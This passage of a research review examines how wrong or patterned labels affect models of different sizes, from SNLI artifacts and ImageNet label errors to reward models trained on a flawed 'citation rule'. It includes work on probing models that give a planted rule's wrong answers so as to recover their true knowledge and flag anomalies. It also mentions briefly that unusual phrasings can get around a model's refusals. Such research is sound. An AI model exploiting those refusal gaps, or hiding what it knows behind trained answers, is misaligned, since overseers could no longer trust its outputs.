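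Image models behave similarly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which models given two equally predictive features usually relied on the one that was easier to read from the model before training. Some models relied on an easy feature even when a harder one predicted the label better.

If these results apply to the citation rule, more pretraining should raise the ratio by making truth easier to detect. But every counterexample in MSGS and in Lovering and colleagues' data was labeled correctly, whereas the company's 200 conflict cases are all labeled incorrectly. None of these studies tested how many wrongly labeled conflict cases it takes to stop a well-pretrained model from using the target feature.

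### Shortcuts for larger models

The models in these experiments are small by later standards, and many of the rules are simple. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted subtler shortcuts and tested them on models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, short texts labeled with emotions, and beer reviews.

For one shortcut, a language model rewrote the Yelp reviews in a formal or casual style. All the five-star reviews in the training data were formal, as were 75% of the four-star reviews, 50% of the three-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews and none of the one-star reviews. One test set followed the same pattern and another reversed it. A model that judged only the content of a review would do equally well on both, so a lower score on the reversed set indicates how much a model relied on style. The scores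 below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight.

| Planted shortcut | BERT | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: formal or casual style | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Yelp: style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Yelp: the word "honestly" | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Emotions: the word "honestly" | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
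| Emotions: phrases that mean "honestly" | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Beer: comments on aroma that match the rating for mouthfeel | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 relied on the shortcut more than the 7-billion-parameter version in eight of the 12 tests, less in three, and about equally in one. The newer Llama 3 was pretrained on more and better data than either, but did worse than the smaller Llama 2 on the beer shortcut and on formal style in Yelp reviews. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may detect subtle features more easily, which would make them more vulnerable to subtle shortcuts.

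That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. On four of the five Yelp tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smaller one even when the shortcut still worked, and both often scored lower than BERT, a much older and smaller model. So the fine-tuning may not have worked equally well for every model. The largest drop in the table, 0.56, wasn't statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that nearly doubling the number of parameters didn't reliably protect the model from the shortcut.

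More recent studies haven't found reliable protection either. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on facts about invented people, with misleading correlations of varying strength. Stronger correlations made the models worse at recalling facts and less likely to decline questions about people absent from the training data. This happened in the larger models too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the data for tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and answering questions from documents, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with two preference-based methods, DPO and KTO. Performance often, but not always, got worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task.

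### Wrong labels in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a rule from a few labeled examples in its prompt, so researchers can test very large models without the expense of further training. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples of each class and reversed some or all of the labels, so that an enthusiastic film review might be labeled "negative". They scored the answers against the original labels and averaged the results over several yes/no tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech.

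Reversing the labels hardly changed the accuracy of small models. With all the labels reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so it was following the examples most of the time. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model whose largest version has 540 billion parameters, fell to as low as 31%. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance, even though the largest probably has 175 billion parameters.

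When every example uses "positive" for bad reviews and "negative" for good ones, the most sensible interpretation is that the person who wrote the prompt has swapped the words, and a human reader would probably swap them too. A model that does the same is marked wrong only because the researchers scored its answers by the usual meaning of the labels, so these errors do not show that larger models are more easily misled.

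Another experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this interpretation. They replaced the labels with meaningless words, such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model could succeed only by working out from the examples what the words stood for. Larger models lost little accuracy, while smaller ones lost much more. This ability to learn what labels mean from examples counts as a success here but as a failure when the labels are reversed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) also treats a model's adaptation to reversed labels as Bayesian learning, in which each example changes the probabilities the model assigns to the next label.

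Obedience could still be a problem for a developer, because a judge model that infers what its labelers want and answers accordingly will be wrong whenever they want the wrong thing. But a labeling shortcut is much less obvious than a complete reversal. The company's labels match the target 80% of the time, and someone who read a few of them could easily conclude that they were meant to record the truth. A model's response to labels that are always reversed is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to the company's labels.

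Large models also still rely on pretrained knowledge. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, never did worse than chance, even with all the labels reversed. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even when the prompt contained as many examples as would fit.

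McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report what looks like the opposite trend. They ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and in several of the winning tasks the prompt conflicts with what models learned in pretraining. One task asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually did so, while larger ones corrected the mistake more often. The two findings are compatible if the difference comes from the examples in the prompts. Wei and colleagues' examples repeatedly contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, but the examples in the repetition task contained no mistakes, so they were consistent with both copying the sentence and writing it correctly.

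### Correct examples that suggest the wrong rule

Examples can mislead even when all their labels are right. In Hindsight Neglect, another winning task, a model has to judge whether someone was right to accept a bet. The prompt contains ten solved examples in which good bets win money and bad bets lose it. The final question breaks this pattern. For example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so he was wrong to accept it, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will answer that he was right.

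In the 2023 results, the smallest models scored at about chance. Accuracy fell below chance for models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or more, and it kept falling in the DeepMind and Anthropic model families. But accuracy rose again in the largest PaLM models, and GPT-4 did well.

This is probably the clearest example of a shortcut that models adopt and later abandon as they become more capable. A weak model can't use either rule. A somewhat stronger one learns to match its answers to the outcomes, and a still stronger one can work out the average result of the bet. If researchers had tested only the models in the middle, they would have concluded that scale makes the problem worse. PaLM's performance also declined and then recovered at the largest model size on another winning task, in which models had to round numbers to a given number of significant figures. Many of the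 larger models consistently rounded to that number of decimal places instead, an easier task that looks similar.

GPT-4's success on Hindsight Neglect doesn't show that it would resist a mistaken guideline, because the task's labels never reward the wrong rule. McKenzie and colleagues had people check the answers to every winning task, since a set of true/false questions with the answers swapped would "almost certainly show inverse scaling". Similarly, if a company tests its reward models on labels from a mistaken guideline, it will count correct judgments as errors wherever the guideline is wrong.

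Stating the intended rule can help when examples are ambiguous. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that adding simple explanations to the examples could steer models toward one feature or another. The evidence is mixed on whether training models to give reasons helps. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) used human-written reasons to train six models with 140 to 774 million parameters to give reasons along with their answers. The shortcuts were already in the datasets rather than planted. Learning to give reasons tended to reduce reliance on shortcuts when there were few training examples, but often increased it when there were many. Within each model family, larger models benefited more.

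Explanations from labelers who follow a mistaken guideline could make a model more likely to learn the shortcut. An explanation such as "Well supported, because it cites a source" accurately describes how the company's labelers decide, and it would teach the shortcut more directly than the mark alone.

### Whether the right answer survives

A model that gives a rule's wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models on correct labels when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and on labels that followed a planted rule when the name was "Bob". They trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

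Several of Bob's rules resemble labeling shortcuts. One comes from a known annotation artifact, in which negation words tend to appear in sentences that people wrote as contradictions.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts that named Alice. They tested them on the hardest quarter, where a developer would be least able to check the answers, in prompts that named Bob. The table gives results for the probing method that did best on average. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than one trained to give Bob's answers, and a score of 1 means it matched one trained on Alice's correct answers.

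| Task | Bob's rule | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.92 |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Its longitude is above zero | 0.92 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | The second contains a negation word | 0.86 |
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one too high | 0.81 |
| Is this the right answer to a science question? | The answer appears in the accompanying passage | 0.40 |

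Across all the tasks, the method recovered 75% of the gap, and the probes recovered more in more capable models. If scale has the same effect on reward models, a larger reward model that had learned a shortcut might be easier to correct using probes, even if its scores were no better. But the probes recovered less than half of the gap for the rule about passages, which is the rule most like the citation rule because both accept an answer when some text seems to support it.

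Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's upcoming answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that contained enough information.

They also looked for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs, using only Alice's easy questions as a reference. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. A developer could use a similar method to find answers that need checking, without examples of the model's mistakes.

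These results are hard to apply to annotation guidelines, mainly because quirky models learn from correct labels as well as wrong ones. Training on Alice's correct answers encourages a model to keep track of the truth, and the name in the prompt indicates when to use it. The company's reward model is trained only on marks that follow the citation rule, so nothing in its training rewards it for preserving what it had learned about truth. OpenAI's probes did find correct answers in student models trained only on weak labels, but the errors in those labels came from a small model rather than a simple rule.

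Later work tried other ways to recover what a model knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word both from the model's activations and from its answers alone. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of adding an outside probe. *MechELK* (2026) applies the quirky-model test to larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, almost six times the size of the largest model in the 2023 study.

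## Human-labeled datasets and models of different sizes

Researchers who plant a rule decide how obvious it is and how often it misleads. Real guidelines leave patterns that nobody chose, so researchers have to look for them in existing datasets that people wrote or labeled. Some of the clearest examples come from natural language inference. In this task, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise means the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction).

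### Predicting the label from half the problem

For SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 67% of the time on SNLI and 52% to 54% of the time on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Always choosing the most common label is right 34% of the time. The classifier did better than that without seeing the premises, which are needed to tell whether a hypothesis follows.

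The classifier could do this because the workers had habits, some of which seem to come from the example in their guideline. The example's premise was "Two dogs are running through a field". Its entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and its neutral hypothesis described some puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words that most strongly indicate entailment, and neutral hypotheses often state a purpose. Other habits have no obvious source in the example, such as the workers' frequent use of "nobody", someone sleeping, or a cat in place of a dog to contradict a premise. Gururangan and colleagues inferred the guideline's influence from the resemblance between the example and the dataset, without collecting new data under a different example.

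These artifacts let a model give the right label for a bad reason, though they don't make any label wrong. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong, then tested three of the best models of the time on both groups. On SNLI, these models were right on 92% to 93% of the items the classifier got right, but on only 69% to 73% of the others. The most accurate model had the smallest gap, at 20.7 points, compared with 23.0 for the least accurate. Three models of different designs can't establish a trend, and the items without helpful artifacts may be harder for other reasons.

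The problem extends beyond these two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the same label on six of ten inference datasets.

Pretrained models might depend on such artifacts less. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports results on MultiNLI test items with the premises removed. BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model called XLNet scored 35% to 36%, no better than always guessing the same label, while two older kinds of network scored about 37% and 45%. However, a pretrained model might give the same label whenever the premise is missing and still treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction when the premise is there. Pretrained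 models can learn these cues. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained one with 14 million parameters on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it did better than chance, although the paper gives its accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another.

### Learning who wrote an item

Some artifacts are specific to one annotator. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in which a small number of workers had written most of the items. They fine-tuned BERT-base with and without a code that identified the writer of each item. They also tested it on items from workers whose writing was not in the training data, using five groups of five workers per dataset, and compared the results with a random split of the same size.

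| Dataset | Items | Workers | Accuracy without writer's code | Accuracy with code | Change on unseen workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | Fell by 12 to 23 points in all five tests |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | Fell in two of five tests, by up to 10 points |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | Fell in three of five tests, by up to 5 points |

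The gain from the code on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. But BERT could often identify the most productive workers from their writing alone, especially in CommonsenseQA, so it may not have needed the code to use their habits.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether unseen workers just write harder questions. For one productive worker at a time, they moved between 10% and 30% of the worker's items into the training data, keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on that worker's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT had needed to learn the worker's style. On MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and its items are spread more evenly among workers. More data therefore doesn't always lead to more copying if it comes from people with different habits, but a shared guideline can give all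 of them the same habit.

### Patterns that begin in the guideline

Parmar and colleagues looked for shared habits by comparing the examples in 14 guidelines with the datasets that workers produced from them. For each guideline, they found the most common pattern of two or more words, counting close variants as the same pattern. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of a guideline's examples and about 60% of the items that workers wrote.

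In the part of the MC-TACO dataset about how long events last, every guideline example asked "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can work out whom or what a passage refers to, 36% of the guideline examples asked for a name, as did 60% of the test questions workers wrote. The examples' influence could be larger than these figures suggest, since the researchers counted only one pattern per dataset and ignored most paraphrases.

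"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so people might have written it even without the examples. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students in language processing to write questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref guidelines, with or without the examples.

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO questions asking "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Quoref questions asking for a name | 32% | 8% |
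| Different patterns in MC-TACO questions | 4 | 10 |
| Different patterns in Quoref questions | 5 | 9 |

The experiment had only ten participants, but it is more direct evidence than a resemblance between a guideline and a finished dataset, because the researchers changed the guideline and observed the effect. It also shows that the examples explain only part of the pattern, at least in MC-TACO.

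### Whether larger models depend on the patterns less

Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on items that fit the guideline's pattern and compared their scores on test items that did and didn't fit it. They concluded that large models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias. On average, the smaller T5 scored 24.5% lower on items without the pattern, and the larger one 8.3% lower. (These are percentages of the score on items with the pattern, not percentage points.)

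The two averages cover different datasets because the researchers tested only one model on DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic. That model was a specialized one, not a version of T5, and its gap of 58% is included in the smaller model's average. The table shows the six datasets on which they tested both versions of T5.

| Dataset | Gap for T5 with 220 million parameters | Gap for T5 with 770 million parameters |
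|---|---|---|
| CLARIQ | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| MultiRC | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| PIQA | 27.5% | 29.8% |
| Quoref | 23.2% | 11.9% |
| ROPES | 26.3% | −0.7% |
| SciQA | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| All six, from average scores | 16.3% | 8.1% |

The gap still halves, but almost all of the improvement comes from Quoref and ROPES, and both results are doubtful. ROPES had only 42 test items with the pattern. On Quoref, the larger model's two scores are identical to those the paper reports for training on the full dataset, so one pair may be a copying mistake. Without these two datasets, the gap is 9.6% for the smaller model and 9.0% for the larger one. For BART, another pretrained model, the average gap over all six datasets fell from 27.9% to 22.2%.

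When the training data included every item, the gap on the six datasets fell from 9.8% to 2.6% as T5 models got larger, but hardly changed for BART (10.5% and 10.4%).

These gaps may also partly reflect difficulty, because questions that don't fit the pattern may be harder for any model. A better measure is how much each model improves on those questions when similar ones are added to its training data. Excluding Quoref because of its suspicious scores, the average gain was 3.4 points for the smaller T5 and 4.0 for the larger one. By this measure, the larger model benefited at least as much as the smaller one from the missing kinds of question, although adding them also gave both models more data.

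Even a stronger result would be weak evidence about wrong rules, because the answers in these datasets are mostly correct whether or not a question fits the pattern. A model can therefore do well on unusual questions without contradicting its labels. It only has to generalize from a narrow set of questions to a wider one, and pretraining should help with that.

### Varying a guideline's examples

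To address this kind of bias before work starts, Parmar and colleagues recommend that guidelines include more varied examples, which a writer could produce by having a language model rephrase the existing ones. Writers could also keep a growing pool of diverse items from the project and show each worker a different random sample. Adding examples may not be enough. In five datasets, workers used the pattern more often than the guideline did, and those guidelines contained 7 to 18 examples, compared with an average of 8.4 across all the guidelines. Parmar and colleagues also advise projects to check for repeated wording while collecting data, and to report whether a model's score depends on it.

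Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test items, so that a model can't score well by recognizing who wrote an item. This split would not reveal a habit that both groups learned from the same guideline. A project could also give the two groups guidelines with different examples.

Repairing a dataset afterward is harder. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a project deletes all contradictions containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes, which creates a new artifact. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make a more general argument in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, using four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge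 "not very good". Balancing all combinations of words would remove this shortcut but would also leave the model nothing to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that more powerful models exploit weaker correlations. Part of their evidence is that larger models quickly did well on datasets whose creators had filtered out easy items. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the best score rose from 79% to 90%. Better reasoning could also explain this increase, so the scores alone don't show that the models used shortcuts.

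Varied examples help only with accidental patterns. If the company with the citation rule illustrated that rule with court rulings, news articles and encyclopedia entries, its labelers would learn more reliably that any citation counts. But they would still mislabel the 120 false answers that have citations.

### Wrong labels in image datasets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for incorrect labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. For each dataset, they flagged items where a model confidently predicted a different label. Five crowd workers then compared the original label with the model's, either for every flagged item or for a sample. If fewer than three accepted the original, the researchers counted it as an error.

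About half of the flagged items were errors. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images. For 1,428 of these, most workers agreed that the model's alternative label was right.

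Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 publicly available networks on these 1,428 images. All the networks were trained on ImageNet's training labels, which cover more than a million images and come from the same labeling process. The table gives results for six of them. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. NASNet-Large had the best accuracy on the original labels.

| Network | Repeated the original wrong label | Gave the corrected label |
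|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 13.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 15.3% | 70.5% |
| NASNet-Large | 19.6% | 66.3% |

The middle column shows error agreement, which is more informative here than on yes/no questions because the models choose among 1,000 categories. The deeper ResNets repeated more of the errors, although most of the increase came between 18 and 34 layers. Capacity alone doesn't explain the ranking, because among the standard VGG networks, an older design, the 11-layer and 19-layer versions both repeated 13.0% of the errors, and the 19-layer version gave the corrected label slightly more often.

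The larger networks were still better on the complete test set, and correcting its labels left the ranking essentially unchanged because few of them were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that, on corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabeled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 would overtake VGG-19 if the share rose by 5 percentage points.

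Neither threshold is reliable. ResNet-18 led ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabeled images. If those images made up 9% of a test set, that lead would amount to about 0.8 points overall, so it could cancel ResNet-50's advantage on the other images only if that advantage were less than one point. The standard versions of the two networks differ by about 6 points on ImageNet, so the mislabeled share would have to be nearer to 40% for them to tie. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses only 18 images. VGG-11 gave the corrected label for 12 and VGG-19 for 7, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

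### Finding errors with one model

The way the researchers found the errors could also have affected the ranking. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 to flag possible errors and included an image in the comparison only if workers accepted that network's alternative label. The ResNet-50 was therefore right about all 1,428 images. Any network that made different mistakes would look worse on this set, whether it was less capable, like AlexNet, or more capable, like NASNet-Large.

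The results suggest that similarity between networks matters. Northcutt and colleagues tested seven designs in versions from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras. In six of the seven, the PyTorch version gave the corrected label more often. For ResNet-50 the difference was 6.9 points, nearly as large as the difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The contrast between ResNet-18 and NASNet-Large is also one between a PyTorch network and a Keras network, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

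In a later check in the same study, experts examined one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every category. They judged a model's proposed label clearly better than the existing one for 17.7% of the flagged images and 3.2% of the unflagged ones. Almost nine in ten images were unflagged, so these rates imply that the method missed about 60% of such errors. A ResNet-50 either repeated these missed errors or failed to detect them, which makes them especially relevant to whether larger networks copy more errors.

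The experts also accepted fewer of the proposed corrections than the crowd workers had, and often thought neither label was right. A capable network that gave a third, better answer would have been marked wrong.

Selection could therefore account for much of the ranking on corrected labels. It explains the ResNet results less well, because a ResNet-50 did the flagging, yet ResNet-18 repeated fewer of the errors than either ResNet-50 in the comparison. Larger networks may have learned more of the labelers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that researchers may also have chosen the designs of newer networks partly because they scored well on these same flawed test labels. The pattern also disappears when a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, so the larger networks usually still ranked the right label highly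 even where they ranked a wrong one first.

### How ImageNet's instructions shaped its labels

Two groups relabeled parts of ImageNet in 2020 using suggestions from several models, which reduces the risk of favoring any one model. Their studies also show where many of the questionable labels came from.

ImageNet's creators searched the web for each category and instructed crowd workers to select the pictures that contained an object of that category, ignoring any other objects. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that workers never chose between categories and didn't know what the alternatives were. In effect, workers answered the easier question of whether a picture contained a particular object instead of the question of what the picture showed.

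Tsipras and colleagues gave new annotators a choice of labels for 10,000 ImageNet images. Of these, 2,156 contained objects from several categories, and in 650 of those, most annotators named a different main object from the one on the label. For example, a picture of a soldier might be labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, although people would label it "military uniform". The networks predicted the original label for such pictures far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. They had learned something about how ImageNet was labeled that people can't see in the pictures.

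Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new judgments for about half of the 50,000 test images and allowed each image to have several correct labels. They then calculated how often an ideal model, which always recognizes the correct labels and picks one at random, would match the original label. For images labeled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, the ideal model would match 30% of the time, while VGG-16 matched 60% and two of the best networks matched 71%. Across 253 categories with this kind of ambiguity, the best networks generally matched the original label more often than the ideal model would, so they must have learned which of the correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

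Among the same networks, those that matched the original labels more often were also better at recognizing what was in the images. The two most accurate chose an acceptable label for about 90.5% of the relabeled images, slightly more often than the original labels themselves (90.0%). NASNet-Large, which had come 29th out of 34 on the mislabeled images, scored 87.6% here, compared with 82.9% for ResNet-50. But the gains were smaller among the more accurate half of the models, where each additional point on the original labels came with 0.51 points on the new ones, compared with 0.86 in the less accurate half. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that people were more likely to accept the answers of more accurate models, and that these models' closer match with the original labels did not fully explain the increase.

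"Monitor" and "desktop computer" are both right for an image of a desktop computer, so a model can learn the preferred label without giving a false answer. These ambiguous images show that capable models can learn arbitrary labeling habits, but the images aren't conflict cases.

A training experiment by Beyer and colleagues is more relevant to wrong labels. They trained ResNets on the original ImageNet data for 90 passes and for 900. With longer training, accuracy on the new labels fell by 0.9 points for ResNet-50 and 1.8 points for ResNet-152. After they removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels conflicted with a strong model's predictions, longer training no longer reduced either network's accuracy on the new labels. This fits the mathematical results on early stopping, in which a student learns more of its labeler's errors as training continues. The bigger drop for ResNet-152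 also suggests that a larger network may lose more accuracy from long training, although ResNet-152 remained more accurate than ResNet-50 throughout.

### Exceptions to a misleading pattern

Other studies use mostly correct labels and test whether larger models do worse on exceptions to a misleading pattern, such as a waterbird photographed on land.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people were women, so the researchers gave exceptions such as blond men extra weight in training to make each group count equally. The narrowest network misclassified 26% of test images in the group where it did worst. The widest networks misclassified more than 60% in their worst group, even though they made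 no mistakes on their training images and were more accurate on average than the narrowest.

Their explanation is that a large network can fit its training labels by following the misleading pattern and memorizing the exceptions. A small network can't memorize them, so it has to find a feature that works for both ordinary cases and exceptions. In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the group with the most errors only when exceptions were rare and the misleading feature was easier to read than the correct one. When exceptions were as common as ordinary cases, larger models did better on the exceptions.

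Developers often don't know which examples are exceptions, so they can't give them extra weight. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied training without such weights in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, using image networks and BERT models of different depths and widths. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, where the misleading feature was a negation word, one of the artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues had found. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. Worst-group performance stayed about the same across sizes for models trained from scratch and for pretrained models on two tasks with celebrity photographs.

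This is some of the best evidence that pretraining changes the effect of size, because Pham and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained versions of the same designs on the same data. But the exceptions in these datasets have correct labels, unlike the conflict cases that a mistaken guideline produces.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) address wrong labels in text more directly in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They trained 50 copies of BERT at each of five sizes, because even two copies of the same size disagreed on 7% to 9% of items. On MultiNLI, the largest models matched the labels about 10 percentage points more often than the smallest overall, but less often on at least 4% of items. Among the items with the largest declines, they found more wrong or disputed labels than usual, along with many correct ones. So in some cases the larger models may have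 looked worse because they didn't repeat a labeling error. This is the reverse of Northcutt and colleagues' result, but it comes from items chosen because the larger models did worse on them, so it doesn't show how often larger models repeated wrong labels across the whole dataset.

### Why the results differ

The studies that compared sizes differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What "more capable" meant | Labeled training data | Problem in the data | Result for more capable models |
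|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parmar and colleagues | More parameters, all pretrained | 1,400 to 19,400 items per dataset | Too many questions of one kind | Smaller gap on average, but not on every dataset |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Larger or newer image networks | Over a million images | Wrong labels | Repeated more errors, with exceptions |
| Beyer and colleagues | More accurate image models, some trained on extra data | Usually over a million images | Wrong labels, and single labels where several were right | Learned labeling habits, but also gave more acceptable answers |
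| Sagawa and colleagues | Wider networks or more features | Thousands of images or more | A misleading feature, with correct labels | Did worse on exceptions that had extra weight |
| Pham and colleagues | Deeper or wider networks, pretrained or not | Thousands of images to hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs | A misleading feature, with correct labels | Did better or about the same on exceptions |
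| Zhong and colleagues | Larger pretrained BERT models | About 400,000 sentence pairs for MultiNLI | Some wrong or disputed labels | Disagreed with some wrong labels that smaller models matched |

The most important difference is probably whether the labels themselves are wrong, because a model has to contradict wrong labels to be right. The clearest signs that stronger models learn labeling habits come from ImageNet, where the habits are in the labels and the networks had a very large number of labels to learn from.

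The effects of pretraining and the amount of labeled data are harder to separate, because the language models in Parmar and colleagues' study were pretrained and then given a few thousand labels, while most of the ImageNet networks were trained from scratch on over a million. Pretraining doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning labeling habits, though. BiT-L, one of the networks that outperformed Beyer and colleagues' ideal model, was pretrained on a large outside collection of images before it learned ImageNet's categories.

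More recent work shows that much larger models still rely on misleading patterns, but it provides less evidence about labelers' mistakes. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current language models depend on links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, so much that an unusual combination can get around a model's refusals. The study didn't include reasoning models, and its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those models trained on. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns to test 15 large models that answer questions about images, and even the best models often followed the patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen before but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

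*Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025) measured whether a model's predictions about one fact moved together with its predictions about an unrelated one, such as a person's hobby and their mother's name. The correlation was much stronger in GPT-2 Medium than in larger models, but it was similar in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. These correlations formed while the models learned to predict text, so they don't show what the models would have learned from a mistaken guideline.

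## Reward models trained on preferences

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a labeler picks one of two answers to the same prompt. The comparison doesn't record why, so the data can be the same whether the labeler followed a written rule, personal taste or sound judgment.

### From choices to scores

Most developers train these models with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a labeler picks the first is

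P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The Bradley-Terry loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

Suppose a labeler compares two answers to the question of whether astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. One is a correct "no" without a link, and the other is a false "yes" with a link to a travel blog. A reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, which predicts that the labeler will choose the correct answer 73% of the time. If the labeler chooses it, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler follows the citation rule and chooses the false answer, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the false answer's score relative to the correct one's. Swapping the two scores would reduce the loss to 0.31.

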